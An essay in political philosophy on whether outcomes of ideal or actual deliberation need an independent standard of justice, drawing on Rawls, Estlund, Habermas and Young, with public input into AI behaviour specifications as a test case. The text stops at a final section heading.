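# Whether norms reached by public deliberation need an independent standard of justice, with public input into AI behaviour as a test case

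## What it means for a standard of justice to be independent

Deliberative democracy is a family of theories in political philosophy which hold that collective decisions owe their standing to public discussion and not to voting alone. Voting by itself adds up what people already want, whereas in discussion people have to give reasons that others could accept, listen to objections, and sometimes change their minds before they vote. The name dates from about 1980, and the theories spread in the 1990s, drawing heavily on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Most versions describe the participants as free and equal. No real meeting fits that description, so theorists distinguish ideal from actual deliberation. *Ideal deliberation* is discussion in which everyone affected takes part freely and equally, and people are swayed only by reasons. *Actual deliberation* is a discussion that took place,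 with real participants, time limits and inequalities.

Some deliberative democrats hold that whatever people would agree to in ideal deliberation is thereby just. Their critics think that justice needs an *independent standard*, a way to test whether an outcome is just without referring to the procedure that produced it. The philosopher David Estlund (1993) argues in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?* that deliberative democrats in particular cannot ignore this question, because they tend to describe voting as pooling judgments about a public matter, while their rivals describe it as tallying preferences. Judgments can be mistaken in a way that preferences cannot, and if a judgment about justice can be mistaken, there must be something that makes it correct or incorrect.

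### Cakes, trials and bets

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *A Theory of Justice* by the philosopher John Rawls (1999; first published in 1971). Rawls sorts procedures by whether anyone can say what the right outcome is without mentioning the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to reach that outcome.

Suppose several people want to divide a cake, and suppose equal shares are fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. If the cutter wants as much cake as possible and is able to cut evenly, they will do so, because the others would leave them the smallest piece of an uneven cut. People know what a fair division is before the cake is cut, and under these conditions they have a method that guarantees it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, and he thinks it is rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

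A criminal trial also has a right outcome, which is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence. But no set of rules guarantees that outcome. A court can follow every rule of evidence and still convict an innocent person, even if nobody has done anything wrong. This is imperfect procedural justice. Rawls puts utilitarians in this category too, because they judge institutions by whether they produce the greatest net balance of satisfaction. Utilitarians have this standard before they consider any procedure, and they treat institutions as more or less reliable means of meeting it.

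In gambling, nobody can say beforehand who ought to end up with the money. If people make a series of bets voluntarily, with zero expected gain and no cheating, any final distribution of the cash is fair, or at least not unfair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is just only because people followed a fair procedure.

Rawls also requires that people actually carry the procedure out. Almost any distribution of cash *could* have come about through fair bets, so if "could have" were enough, almost any distribution would count as fair. This is a problem for treating ideal deliberation as a pure procedure, since nobody has ever carried out an ideal deliberation. A defender can answer that the claim concerns what people *would* agree to, which is much narrower than what they could agree to. That answer works if ideal deliberation leads to only one result, but if it could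 lead to several, Rawls's worry returns.

The other condition is that the background must be fair. The bets make the result fair because the terms of betting were already fair, independently of the betting. When Rawls applies the idea to income and wealth, he likewise requires a just constitution and just economic institutions first, and even then he claims only that results within some range are just. So even the best-known account of pure procedural justice requires a good deal of justice to be in place before the procedure starts.

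### Justice, legitimacy and authority

A person can object that a political decision is unjust, that it is illegitimate or that it lacks authority, and each objection needs a separate answer. Suppose a parliament follows the proper procedure to pass a tax that falls too heavily on poor households. The tax is unjust, but it may still be permissible for the state to collect it from people who voted against it, in which case it is legitimate. Estlund (1996), in *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice in John Rawls's Political Liberalism*, describes the requirements of legitimacy as, roughly, what makes it permissible to use coercive public powers. Authority goes beyond legitimacy. It is a right to rule, which on most accounts brings with it a duty to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, someone may think democracy better than every alternative and still deny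 that citizens have a duty to obey its decisions.

Rawls called legitimacy "a weaker idea than justice", a remark the philosopher Silje Langvatn builds on in *Legitimate, but unjust; just, but illegitimate* (2016). On her reading of Rawls, a law can be somewhat unjust and still legitimate, but a grossly unjust law is illegitimate however properly the legislature passed it. She also thinks a law can be just but illegitimate. If a general seizes power and decrees a perfectly fair tax, for example, the tax is just, but the general had no right to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) interprets Rawls as holding that just political institutions are always legitimate. The two readings are compatible if the encyclopedia's claim is about whole institutions and Langvatn's is about single laws.

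The distinction between legitimacy and justice matters because much of what philosophers have written in favour of procedures is about legitimacy. Pure proceduralists, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, hold that a democratic decision is legitimate as long as it results from a suitably constrained democratic process. Someone can accept this and still think the decision unjust. An argument that people may enforce the result of a fair discussion therefore does not show that the result is just.

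### Independent of what?

The word "independent" has at least three uses in this debate, and a good part of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

A standard may be independent of any *actual* deliberation. This modest demand requires only a test by which the outcome of a real discussion can be wrong. Suppose the landowners of a village meet without the landless and vote to fence off the common pasture. Someone who says "the landless would never have agreed to this, had they been there and had the others listened" is applying such a test, because they are judging the actual vote against a hypothetical deliberation.

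A standard may also be independent of *ideal* deliberation. In that case, even free, equal and perfectly reasonable participants do not create the facts about what is just. At best they discover them, and perhaps they could miss them. The utilitarian standard is independent in this way.

A standard may also be needed beforehand, to define ideal deliberation. If a meeting where women may not speak does not count as free and equal, then the principle that women may speak applies before the ideal discussion begins, so the discussion cannot establish it. Such a requirement is a *built-in standard*, like the no-cheating rule in Rawls's example of the bets. It is debatable whether a built-in standard is independent, because it is part of the description of the procedure but not a result of the procedure. The objection that "free and equal" already means equal liberty (the same basic freedoms for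 each person, including speech, conscience and political participation) depends on whether built-in standards count as independent.

A theorist can consistently accept a standard of justice independent of actual deliberation and reject one independent of ideal deliberation. In the village example, a theorist who identifies justice with what ideal deliberation would yield condemns the landowners' vote, because the landless would not have agreed. But if the landless, present and fully heard, would have agreed to the fence for good reasons of their own, the same theorist says that the fence is just and that there is no further question. A utilitarian can work out that the fence lowers total satisfaction and say that everyone in the ideal discussion was wrong. The two theorists differ over whether ideal discussants could be in error, even though they may agree about every real meeting.

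Rawls's principles of justice are an example of the modest kind of independence. They are, as Langvatn quotes him, the principles that people "would choose in an initial situation that is fair". A parliament's vote cannot change them, but they are still defined by a hypothetical choice.

A theory can mention ideal deliberation without needing it, so it is not always obvious whether its standard of justice is independent of that deliberation. Estlund's test is to remove the deliberators and see whether the standard changes. If it does not, the standard is independent of ideal deliberation, whatever the theory's author calls it. For example, if the best building is whichever one fully informed deliberators would agree is the tallest, then the best building is simply the tallest, and the deliberators can be removed. But if what is just is whatever people with different motives and preferences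 would agree to after deliberation, there is apparently no property like tallness that could replace their agreement. Estlund applies the test to the philosopher David Gauthier, who traced the authority of a constitution to unanimous agreement. If fully informed parties are only looking for institutions that avoid waste, in the sense that no alternative would be better for some and worse for none, then a computer programmed to find such institutions would do just as well.

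Theories that pass have a different difficulty. Estlund argues that the correct answer to a question cannot consist in people's judgments about what the answer is. If the ideal discussants ask one another "is this just?", and "just" means "whatever we end up judging to be just", they have nothing to discuss. The natural solution is to have them ask a different question, such as whether each of them can accept a rule given what it would do to everybody, and to reserve the word "just" for the rules that pass. That seems coherent, but the whole theory then depends on how one describes the discussants and their question, and this description is where standards get built in.

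### Norms for AI behaviour

The same questions arise about norms for AI behaviour, which are only a few years old. Such a norm specifies what an AI system should do, or refuse to do, in some type of situation, such as not making fraudulent claims when it markets a product. Developers collect these norms in a written *behaviour specification*. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec.

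Developers use these documents to train AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual method. The system produces outputs, human raters or another AI model evaluate them against the written specifications, and the developer adjusts the system so that its outputs match the specifications more closely. The cycle then repeats. Some systems also retrieve the specifications and reason about them before answering. Users can still trick systems into breaking their norms. But a single sentence in a specification can affect what a very large number of people can get from an assistant, and most of them had no part in writing the specification.

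Developers usually write the specifications themselves. Kolt and colleagues complain that the choice of principles is often opaque and lacks sufficient public input. Public input here means any organised way of asking members of the public how an AI system should behave. They mention several ways to include it. Researchers can collect preferences and judgments from demographically varied populations and use them in training, derive principles from users' feedback, or bring people together to deliberate and take principles from their conclusions. Only the last involves deliberation, and in all of them somebody still has to decide what to do with the result.

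### A panel votes 72 to 28

In a hypothetical case, a developer convenes a public panel of 100 people to discuss how its AI assistant should treat religion. After deliberating, the panel votes 72 to 28 that the assistant should refuse to help write material promoting a certain minority religion. The norm doesn't apply to other religions.

Many readers will feel that something has gone wrong. What, if anything, makes the result unjust? The size of the majority probably isn't the reason, since a vote of 100 to 0 by a panel with no believers on it would trouble most people just as much. Deciding whether the result is just also would not settle whether the developer may impose the norm on users who disagree, or whether it has a duty to adopt the norm. The developer's legitimacy differs from a state's because a user can try another assistant. Langvatn reports that, for Rawls, questions of legitimacy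 are less pressing where cooperation is voluntary and nobody enforces the rules by coercion. This is less reassuring the more other assistants follow the same norm.

The main positions would answer roughly as follows. These are extrapolations, several of them from views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys.

- A pure proceduralist about justice would say that nothing makes the result unjust, provided that the procedure was fair and the panel followed it.
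- Instrumentalists, who value democracy only for its results, would compare the norm with the outcome that their ideal of justice requires, and would give the vote no weight of its own.
- For Habermas, the result is unjust if the people affected, believers included, could not all accept it in ideal deliberation.
- Iris Marion Young, a theorist of inclusion, would ask whether the believers had a place in the discussion and could speak there without others dominating them.
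- Critics who press the equal-liberty objection would say that the norm denies believers a freedom that everyone else keeps, and that the organisers had already assumed equal freedom when they called the panel free and equal.
- The Rawls of *A Theory of Justice* would test the norm against principles that people would choose in a fair initial situation, where equal basic liberties come first (though someone could object that believers can still write their own leaflets, so that no basic liberty is at stake).
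- Estlund would allow that the panel may have made a mistake about justice, and that its decision might still be legitimate if every qualified point of view could accept the procedure as close to the best available at finding right answers, and better than chance.
- Cristina Lafont, who rejects the idea that citizens should defer to whoever is likelier to be right, would say that the 72 owe the others a justification addressed to them as equals.
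- Kolt and colleagues, who propose law as a lower bound on AI behaviour, would check the norm against the law of the relevant jurisdiction, which is independent of the panel but is itself the work of legislatures and courts.

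## Habermas on why ideal deliberation settles what is just

For more than three decades, Jürgen Habermas defended and revised his argument that ideal deliberation settles what is just. He was born on 18 June 1929 (The Irish Times, *Jürgen Habermas, German philosopher and sociologist, dies aged 96*, 2026), and NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026) reported his death on 14 March 2026. His last book, *Things Needed to Get Better*, appeared in December 2025. Late in his career he restated his theory of justice, which he called discourse ethics, in the introduction to *Diskursethik* (2009), a collection of his essays.

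In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), Habermas considers people who no longer share the religion their morality once rested on. They still argue about right and wrong and think some answers are better than others, and they want to settle their conflicts without force or bargaining. They try to agree on what a good life is, but fail. All they still share is the practice of giving one another reasons, so Habermas looks for a standard of justice in that practice.

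Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on rules they could will as laws for everyone, a test each person can carry out alone. Habermas thinks this test works only where people are alike enough to imagine one another's lives accurately. Otherwise, each person has to examine a rule from their own understanding of themselves and the world, and then they have to convince one another.

Habermas's claim covers only questions of justice, by which he means questions about what is equally in everyone's interest. Whether a particular person should become a doctor is not such a question, because the answer depends on that person's history and talents, and nobody expects the whole world to agree on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, many critics deny that questions of justice separate cleanly from questions about the good life, and Habermas conceded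 that there is a "remnant of the good at the core of the right".

### What D and U require

Habermas states his view in two principles. Under the *discourse principle* (D), in its 1992 wording, a norm of action is valid only if it is one "to which all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse".

"All possibly affected persons" includes people outside the group that is deciding. "Could agree" makes the test hypothetical, so a norm can pass without anyone having voted on it. "As participants in rational discourse" requires that people agree because the reasons convince them. Habermas calls this kind of agreement an *Einverständnis* and distinguishes it from a *Vereinbarung*, a contract that each party enters for its own advantage. A union and an employer who settle on a 4 per cent pay rise because neither can afford a strike have made a *Vereinbarung*, which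 does not show that 4 per cent is fair.

D gives only a necessary condition. A norm that someone affected could not accept is invalid, but D leaves open whether a norm that everyone could accept might still be unjust. Anyone who holds that ideal deliberation *settles* what is just also needs the converse. Habermas supplies it, at least in his 1996 wording, with the *universalization principle* (U), under which a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its "general observance" for each person's "interests and value-orientations".

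A norm might require people with more water than they need to share it with anyone who would otherwise go thirsty. "General observance" means that the discussants consider what would happen if everybody followed this norm. They also consider side effects, for example that people may stop digging wells if they have to share the water. These effects need only be foreseeable, so presumably a norm can be valid given what people know now and lose its validity when they learn more.

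"Interests" covers a farmer's need to keep animals alive. "Value-orientations" covers a devout household's wish to keep water for ritual washing. Habermas includes these so that the discussion does not push a minority's view of the world aside. "Jointly" means that the farmer and the household have to see the norm from each other's position, and they may have to revise how they describe their own wants, for instance by working out together what counts as needing water. They must also accept the norm freely, for reasons that hold from everyone's standpoint, so "It's my well" is not enough unless the others can see why ownership should matter here.

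The 1983 version of U also required people to prefer the norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives. The 1996 wording lacks this clause, though Habermas gives the older formula with the clause in his 2009 introduction. The clause matters because "could accept" is a weak test. Perhaps everyone could accept sharing water in equal amounts, and everyone could also accept sharing it according to need. Without the clause, both norms pass, but people cannot follow both. A hypothetical procedure that allows several incompatible results has not settled which of them is just, so Habermas's claim is easier to defend with the clause.

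### What people assume when they argue

Habermas's argument for U begins with ordinary speech. Suppose a woman tells her brother, "You had no right to read my letter." On Habermas's account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains it, she makes three claims at once: that he read the letter, that reading it was wrong, and that she means what she says. Usually the listener accepts such claims, or a quick reminder clears up the disagreement. If the brother keeps asking why it was wrong, they have to start giving reasons, which Habermas calls *discourse*.

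He thinks that people who enter a discourse cannot avoid making certain assumptions about it. Habermas lists four as the most important:

- Nobody has shut out a person who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal chance to contribute.
- The participants mean what they say.
- Neither outside pressure nor inner compulsion affects the participants, so that they say yes or no only because of the better reasons.

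A discussion that met all four conditions would be ideal deliberation, which Habermas at first called the *ideal speech situation*. He later dropped the phrase because, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, it suggested a state that real discussions have to match or at least approximate. He came to see the four conditions as things people take for granted whenever they rely on a discussion to test a claim, even though real discussions rarely meet them and nobody can verify that one has. The assumptions still affect what people do. If the family sides with the sister, and the brother then learns that she paid their aunt to support her, everyone has a reason to reopen the question.

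### From the assumptions to U

Habermas identifies the assumptions people have to make by looking for *performative contradictions*, in which the content of an assertion conflicts with what the speaker must take for granted in order to assert it. The standard example is "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Similarly, if the chair of a committee announces, "We convinced everyone that the rule is right, and we did it by locking out the people who objected," the exclusion undermines the claim to have convinced everyone. A sceptic who tries to refute the four assumptions by argument would have to rely on them while doing so. The sceptic could refuse to argue at all, but Habermas replies that people argue in every society and have no other practice that serves the same purpose.

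The derivation of U then goes as follows.

1. People who dispute a norm by argument assume that everyone can take part, with equal chances to speak, sincerely and without coercion.
2. They also know what it would mean to justify a norm. They would have to show that everyone affected could accept it, as in D.
3. Since everyone takes part on equal terms, the discussion brings up all the interests and values that the norm affects. A reason that slights somebody's interests will not convince that person, so only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can succeed.
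4. Since nobody deceives or coerces anyone, only such reasons can lead people to accept the norm.
5. Since they are all trying to reach an understanding with one another, they accept the norm jointly.
6. A norm that people accept in this way is one whose consequences for each person they could all freely and jointly accept. This is the condition in U.

If this is right, anyone who seriously argues about norms is already committed to U, whether they know it or not.

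The argument depends heavily on step 2. The four assumptions let everybody speak, but it is D that gives each person a veto. Without D, the participants could hear everyone out and then outvote some of them. People can also deny D without a performative contradiction. A utilitarian can argue openly and honestly with anyone that a norm is right if it produces the most satisfaction, even if some people could never accept it. The utilitarian may be wrong, but arguing for the claim doesn't contradict it.

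According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas held that performative contradictions help to identify the rules of argument but do not justify them, and he denied that they could establish the universalization principle (U). His colleague Karl-Otto Apel, by contrast, wanted to give ethics an ultimate foundation in the conditions of communication. Habermas still disagreed with Apel in 2009. He thought that nobody could prove the assumptions of argument to be "transcendentally necessary", and that one can only show, case by case, that people who argue cannot reject them.

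The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no critic, and no follower except possibly William Rehg, thinks the logical derivation of the universalization principle (U) succeeds. The older entry is more favourable, and says that U follows from the discourse principle (D) together with Habermas's account of argument and the premise that moral norms bind everyone unconditionally. The two verdicts are compatible, because someone who doubts U will probably doubt D too.

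Habermas lowered his ambitions over time. In 1973 he thought the structure of human communication made a separate moral principle unnecessary, a view he later called a short cut that hid how much he had left to justify. In 1983 he tried to derive U from the rules of argument and a weak idea of what it is to justify a norm. By the 1990s he was introducing U as "nothing more than a proposal arrived at abductively", meaning a hypothesis that seems to explain the matter best, and he relied on further premises about how modern societies developed. Amy Allen and other critics find these premises Eurocentric. Seyla Benhabib suggested dropping U and supporting D with two openly moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Her version is easier to defend, but it requires people to accept some morality before they deliberate.

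### From arguing to acting

Even if U follows from the rules of argument, critics argue that obeying those rules does not by itself create a duty to act on the result. A chess player must move the bishop diagonally, but that rule creates no duties after the game. Likewise, a landlord who debates evictions with his tenants may have to let them speak, but it is not obvious why he should owe them anything afterwards.

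Other critics call the argument circular because Habermas builds fairness into the rules and then derives a moral principle from them. Habermas replies that the rules are not moral rules. Open access to a discussion does not imply that any norm of action binds everybody. The equal right to speak and the absence of coercion apply only within the argument, not to how people treat each other elsewhere. In *Diskursethik* he adds that he did not stipulate the assumptions, because people can find them in a practice that already exists.

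This reply helps with the circularity but makes the gap more visible. Habermas agrees that rules with no moral force cannot create a moral duty by themselves. He answers that the duty is part of what people are discussing. The tenants claim that landlords *must not* evict people without notice, which is already a claim about what landlords have to do outside the meeting. The participants then test whether this claim deserves everyone's recognition. If the landlord comes to accept it, he cannot object that he only agreed to a debate, because he has also accepted that he must give notice.

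That seems a good answer to a landlord who loses the argument and denies that anything follows. It has less force against a landlord who never argues about evictions and just uses his bargaining power, since he makes no claim that others could test. Nor does it ensure that anyone will act on what was agreed, because people can do things they know they have no good reason to do. Habermas admits that there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action".

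### How rightness differs from truth

Someone could accept U as the best method for finding out what is just and still think that justice consists in something else. Habermas rules this out with his account of rightness. In his writings of the early 1970s, he seems to have explained both truth and rightness by what everyone would agree to in an ideal discussion. He later gave up this explanation for truth but kept it for rightness. He discusses the difference in "Rightness versus Truth", a chapter of *Truth and Justification*.

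Whether a well's water is safe to drink depends on what is in the water. People could weigh all the available evidence in a faultless discussion, agree that the water is safe, and still fall ill from drinking it. Agreement is at best a sign that a factual statement is true, because the statement may be false however well someone has justified it.

Habermas thinks a norm is right if it is worthy of everyone's recognition, which it is if everyone could accept it under ideal conditions. He does not think moral facts exist independently of people the way bacteria do. The older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view "ideal warranted assertibility", meaning that a norm's rightness consists in the fact that people would be justified in asserting it after an ideal discussion. If they agree in such a discussion to share water according to need, their agreement helps make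 that norm right, whereas their agreement that the water was safe did not make it safe.

Habermas argues that people cannot make whatever they like right by agreeing to it, because they do not choose the test for what is right. "What is not at our disposal here is the moral point of view", he writes, meaning the structure and procedure of argument. So he accepts a standard of justice independent of actual deliberation, but not one independent of ideal deliberation.

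Habermas avoids the circle Estlund warned of, in which "just" means whatever people judge to be just, because he has them ask whether the practice is equally in everyone's interest. But if sharing by need is equally in everyone's interest, perhaps a well-informed observer could find this out alone, and the discussion would only confirm it. Habermas's best answer is that people do not have a finished set of interests before they talk. Until the farmer and the devout household have worked out together what counts as needing water, the observer has no complete list of needs to consult. This is plausible for ritual washing, but much less so for the interest in avoiding torture, which is clear enough before anybody discusses it.

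McMahon raises a similar problem in a criticism summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If only a joint judgment can make a norm valid, each participant has to wait for everyone else's verdict and has no reason to judge the norm from their own perspective. If the participants judge separately and happen to agree, each could apparently have reached the conclusion without the others. Habermas needs an account in which people judge for themselves but learn from one another what they are judging. Discourse theorists still disagree about how ideal agreement relates to rightness.

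### Why a real agreement can be mistaken

Habermas thinks that a person's moral judgment about what is just is fully reasonable only if it comes out of a real discussion with the people affected, rather than an imagined ideal one. He criticised Rawls for designing the norms of a just society "on the drafting table". But no real discussion includes everyone. Unborn people and patients in a coma, for example, cannot take part, so others have to speak for them.

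A real agreement is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a norm is just. Someone may have been absent, kept quiet out of fear, or deceived themselves about their own motives. Even without these problems, a later objection or an unexpected side effect may show that people accepted the norm too soon. This is why Habermas describes agreement on norms as an expression of "the fallible reason of deliberating subjects".

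Some agreements are much better evidence than others. When village landowners vote to fence off the common pasture without hearing the landless, their agreement is almost no evidence at all. An agreement that all the villagers reach after a month of open argument is much better evidence, although someone might still discover that the fence cuts a neighbouring village off from its water. According to the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can achieve at most a partial justification for many moral rules, where the arguments do not convince everyone but nobody has conclusively defeated them.

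This leaves Habermas with a dilemma. If people can learn what is just only through a real discussion with everyone affected, they can almost never know it. If a few people may speak for the rest, they are doing much the same as Kant's solitary individual, who also has to imagine what others would say. The encyclopedia's current entry concludes that by this point the difference between Habermas and Kant has almost disappeared. This does not refute Habermas's account of rightness, because a norm's rightness could consist in the fact that everyone would accept it, even if people had only poor ways of finding that out.

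### Why legitimate law can be unjust

Legislatures decide questions on which citizens' interests and moral views conflict, and often the best they can do is compromise. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas therefore gives law its own principle, the *principle of democracy*. Under this principle, a statute may claim legitimacy only if it "can meet with the assent of all citizens" in a legally established, discursive process of legislation.

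The principle of democracy requires the agreement of citizens, whereas U requires the agreement of everyone affected, wherever they live. Under U, people accept a norm because it is equally in the interest of all. Citizens can also accept a law because it fits their country's own values, is efficient, or is a fair compromise between interests that nobody could reconcile. Habermas claims to derive the principle of democracy from D and the form of modern law, without using U. He derives a set of basic rights from the same two sources.

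Suppose a parliament divides a river's water between farms and cities. It hears all sides, they reach a compromise, and every citizen could assent to the law. But the river flows into another country, where the law leaves many people without enough water. Because the law affects them, their refusal counts under U, and the law is unjust even though it meets the condition in the principle of democracy.

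Habermas might not call the river law legitimate, because he also writes that legitimate laws must not "contradict basic moral principles". Read strictly, this means that no unjust law is legitimate, and the citizens were wrong to think that this one was. But he elsewhere describes legitimacy as a presumption, as the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Citizens are entitled to presume that the results of a democratic process are reasonable if it is inclusive enough and properly conducted. That presumption can be false, so on this reading the river law is legitimate and unjust. The strict reading doesn't make procedures any more reliable, since parliament could follow every rule and still fail to produce a legitimate law.

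The strict reading is also hard to reconcile with Habermas's claim that the democratic procedure is the only source of a law's legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this reading, morality seems to limit democratic lawmaking from outside. Habermas denies this because he thinks morality enters the law through the basic rights in a constitution. Those rights help the people downstream only if the constitution extends them to foreigners.

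## Young on inclusive deliberation, and what inequality does to it

Iris Marion Young (1949–2006), a political theorist at the University of Chicago, shared Habermas's confidence in ideal deliberation but thought much more about what happens when the people deliberating are unequal. In the first chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argues that inclusive deliberation leads to just outcomes under ideal conditions. Those conditions rarely hold in existing societies, where people with power can use democratic procedures to keep it. In a review of the book, Jaeger describes the chapter's account of justice as a revised version of Habermas's theory of communicative action.

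### Why including everyone should lead to justice

Suppose a town has to save money and considers ending its night bus. Almost all its riders are cleaners who work in the town's offices, and many of them live in the next district.

Young's ideal has four conditions: inclusion, political equality, reasonableness and publicity. Inclusion means everyone the decision affects takes part, in person or through representatives, so the town has to hear the cleaners from the next district too. Political equality means they take part on equal terms, with a real chance to speak and nobody in a position to threaten them. A cleaner who thinks her employer will dismiss her for speaking up does not have that chance. Reasonableness means being willing to listen to people who think you are wrong, and to change your mind if they have a point. Publicity means participants answer to people whose experiences and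 interests differ from their own, so they have to explain themselves in terms those people can understand and could accept.

These conditions resemble the four assumptions that Habermas finds in every serious argument. But Young treats them as ideals for judging political processes, most of which fall short. She does not try to show that anyone who argues is already committed to them, so she has nothing like Habermas's derivation of U and needs some other reason to think that this kind of deliberation leads to justice.

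Her reason is that participants have to justify their claims to people in different situations. A driver who wants the town to spend the money on a car park has to say why the town *ought* to build it, not just that he wants it, and the cleaners will ask why his convenience matters more than their getting home. Only some demands survive this. People also learn things they could not have worked out alone. Councillors who drive to work may not know that the last evening bus leaves twenty minutes before the cleaners finish.

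In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the book's third chapter, Young reports that many deliberative democrats ask citizens to put local and group loyalties aside and look for what they have in common. She thinks this wastes what people know because of their position. For example, if the cleaners may speak only as citizens in general, they can't tell the others about the twenty minutes.

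All this makes a just decision more likely, but it may not guarantee one. Well-educated people are often good at presenting their own interest as everybody's. The driver can say that a car park will bring in shoppers, whose spending will pay for public services. The cleaners may see what is wrong with this argument, or they may not have the figures they need to see it.

Young's claim also seems to differ in kind from Habermas's. For Habermas, a norm's rightness *consists in* the fact that everyone would accept it under ideal conditions. Young's argument seems to be causal, since it is about how deliberation changes people's claims and knowledge. If deliberation causes just outcomes, justice has to be something other than whatever deliberation produces.

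### Self-development and self-determination

For Young, a just society has institutions that support self-development and self-determination for all its members. *Self-development* is being able to learn and use satisfying skills in settings where other people recognise them, and to express one's experience where others will listen. The corresponding injustice is *oppression*, which consists of institutional processes that systematically prevent some people from developing and using their capacities. *Self-determination* is being able to take part in deciding what one does and the conditions under which one does it. The corresponding injustice is *domination*, which consists of institutional conditions that prevent people from taking part in those decisions.

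If the night bus stops and the cleaners lose their jobs, or give up the evening classes they took before work, their self-development suffers. If officials decide about the bus without asking them, the cleaners have no say over something that shapes their working lives, even if the bus keeps running.

Young apparently has a standard for outcomes besides the procedure, at least in self-development. Estlund's test, described earlier, is to remove the deliberators and see whether the standard changes. Self-determination fails this test because it partly consists in taking part in decisions, but self-development seems to pass. Suppose a country's schools give deaf children no language they can use fluently. Nobody needs to know how the country chose its schools policy, or what an ideal discussion would have recommended, to see that these children are unable to develop their capacities.

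A defender of the procedure could say that an ideal discussion would never produce that policy, because deaf people would take part and the others would listen. That may well be true, but the defender is then predicting that the procedure will meet an independent standard of justice, and so is assuming that one exists.

A better reply is that "satisfying skills" and "recognise" are too vague for an outsider to apply. Only the people concerned can say which skills satisfy them and what counts as recognition. Habermas made a similar point about interests that people work out by talking. This reply shows that a society needs discussion to find out what self-development requires in detail, but not that the discussion is what makes it unjust to deprive children of a language.

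So Young seems to have an independent standard, at least for part of justice. It rules out some outcomes without choosing among the rest. For example, the town can decide only through discussion whether the night bus should run every half hour or every hour.

### Starting from justice

Young saw that her argument about ideal deliberation is circular. She writes that ideal deliberation leads to just outcomes because it "begins from the starting point of justice" (quoted in Levinson 2001, *Deliberative Democracy and Justice*).

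The circle comes from the condition of political equality. For the cleaners to speak as freely as the councillors, they must not depend on anyone who could punish them for it. They also need enough schooling to follow the budget, enough free time to attend, and some confidence that others will take them seriously. A society that gave everyone these things would already have removed much of what Young calls oppression and domination. Ferguson, in *Justice and the politics of identity*, reads her as holding that equality and inclusion require the elimination of structural injustice, the disadvantage people suffer because of their position in society rather than one person's wrongdoing. On this reading, Young is claiming roughly that a just society will make just decisions.

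That claim has content, because even people who start as equals could make unjust decisions. They might vote away the rights of an unpopular group, or agree to a series of harmless-looking changes that leave one family owning the town. Young gives reasons to think this would not happen under her conditions. But the claim can't explain where justice comes from, because a good deal of it has to exist before the deliberation starts. In the terms of the earlier sections, Young has a large built-in standard. Habermas's conditions apply to how people treat one another in an argument, whereas hers also depend on schools, jobs and incomes. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson accept that principles must come first, but they let deliberators revise them.

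Young is more worried about the practical problem. Existing societies are unjust, and a theory that works only for just societies doesn't tell anyone how to improve unjust ones. There is also a vicious circle in which people with more money and status have more influence on decisions, and the decisions then protect their money and status. *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* describes a related danger, that unfair procedures and inadequate norms of justice will reinforce one another. For example, if the rich have always dominated a town's meetings, people may come to think it fair for whoever pays the most tax to speak first.

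Young argues that disadvantaged groups should take part in politics even while conditions are unfair. In a passage that Levinson quotes, she writes that they "cannot wait for the process to become fair" and have to "struggle for greater justice under conditions of inequality".

### Keeping people out, and ignoring them once they are in

Young describes two ways in which unequal societies leave people out. *External exclusion* keeps them out of the discussion or the decision, for instance because officials settle the matter privately beforehand or because the meeting takes place while the cleaners are at work. *Internal exclusion* happens when people take part but others ignore, dismiss or patronise them. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and minutes that record only who attended and spoke will not show it.

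Internal exclusion often works through expectations about how to speak. Many people take a calm, orderly argument more seriously than an angry one, and people with more education have had more practice at producing it. A cleaner who says, in tears, that she walked home for two hours in the snow has given the meeting relevant information, but some listeners will notice only that she is upset. Young therefore wants to widen what counts as a contribution. She recommends that participants greet and acknowledge one another before they argue, and she defends rhetoric and personal stories as ways of reaching people who don't share the speaker's experience. She recognises that speakers can also use them to manipulate listeners.

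Levinson compares this with James Bohman's *Public Deliberation* (1996), which distinguishes three inequalities. Some people have less access to public discussion. Others have access but are less able to use it. Still others are in "political poverty", Bohman's term for having had so little chance to develop political skills that they are unlikely to take part at all. Bohman thinks deliberation can do some good even before a society removes its economic inequalities. He wants marginalised people to be able to start a public discussion, keep their issue on the agenda and affect the result. This requires more than a turn to speak, because someone who only answers other people's questions may have little influence however long she talks.

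A case from South Africa illustrates how democratic procedures can protect people who already have power. In *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women in Contexts of Traditional Political Authority*, Deveaux (2016) recounts how unelected local chiefs gained from the transition to democracy in the 1990s, because politicians feared the chiefs would boycott elections and thought they could deliver votes. Women's organisations won an important fight when the chiefs failed to get customary law exempted from the constitution's equality clause. But parliament passed laws in 2003 and 2004 that, by Deveaux's account, reinforced the chiefs' power over communal land, and in many places chiefs began revoking women's access to it. Many of these women were poor and raising families alone.

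Deveaux concludes that bringing women into political discussions may change little, because a woman who depends on a chief or a husband still depends on him during the meeting. Her case is better evidence about democratic procedures in general than about deliberation, because she describes much of what happened as bargaining among elites. A deliberative democrat would reply that deliberation should replace such bargaining.

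### The activist's objections

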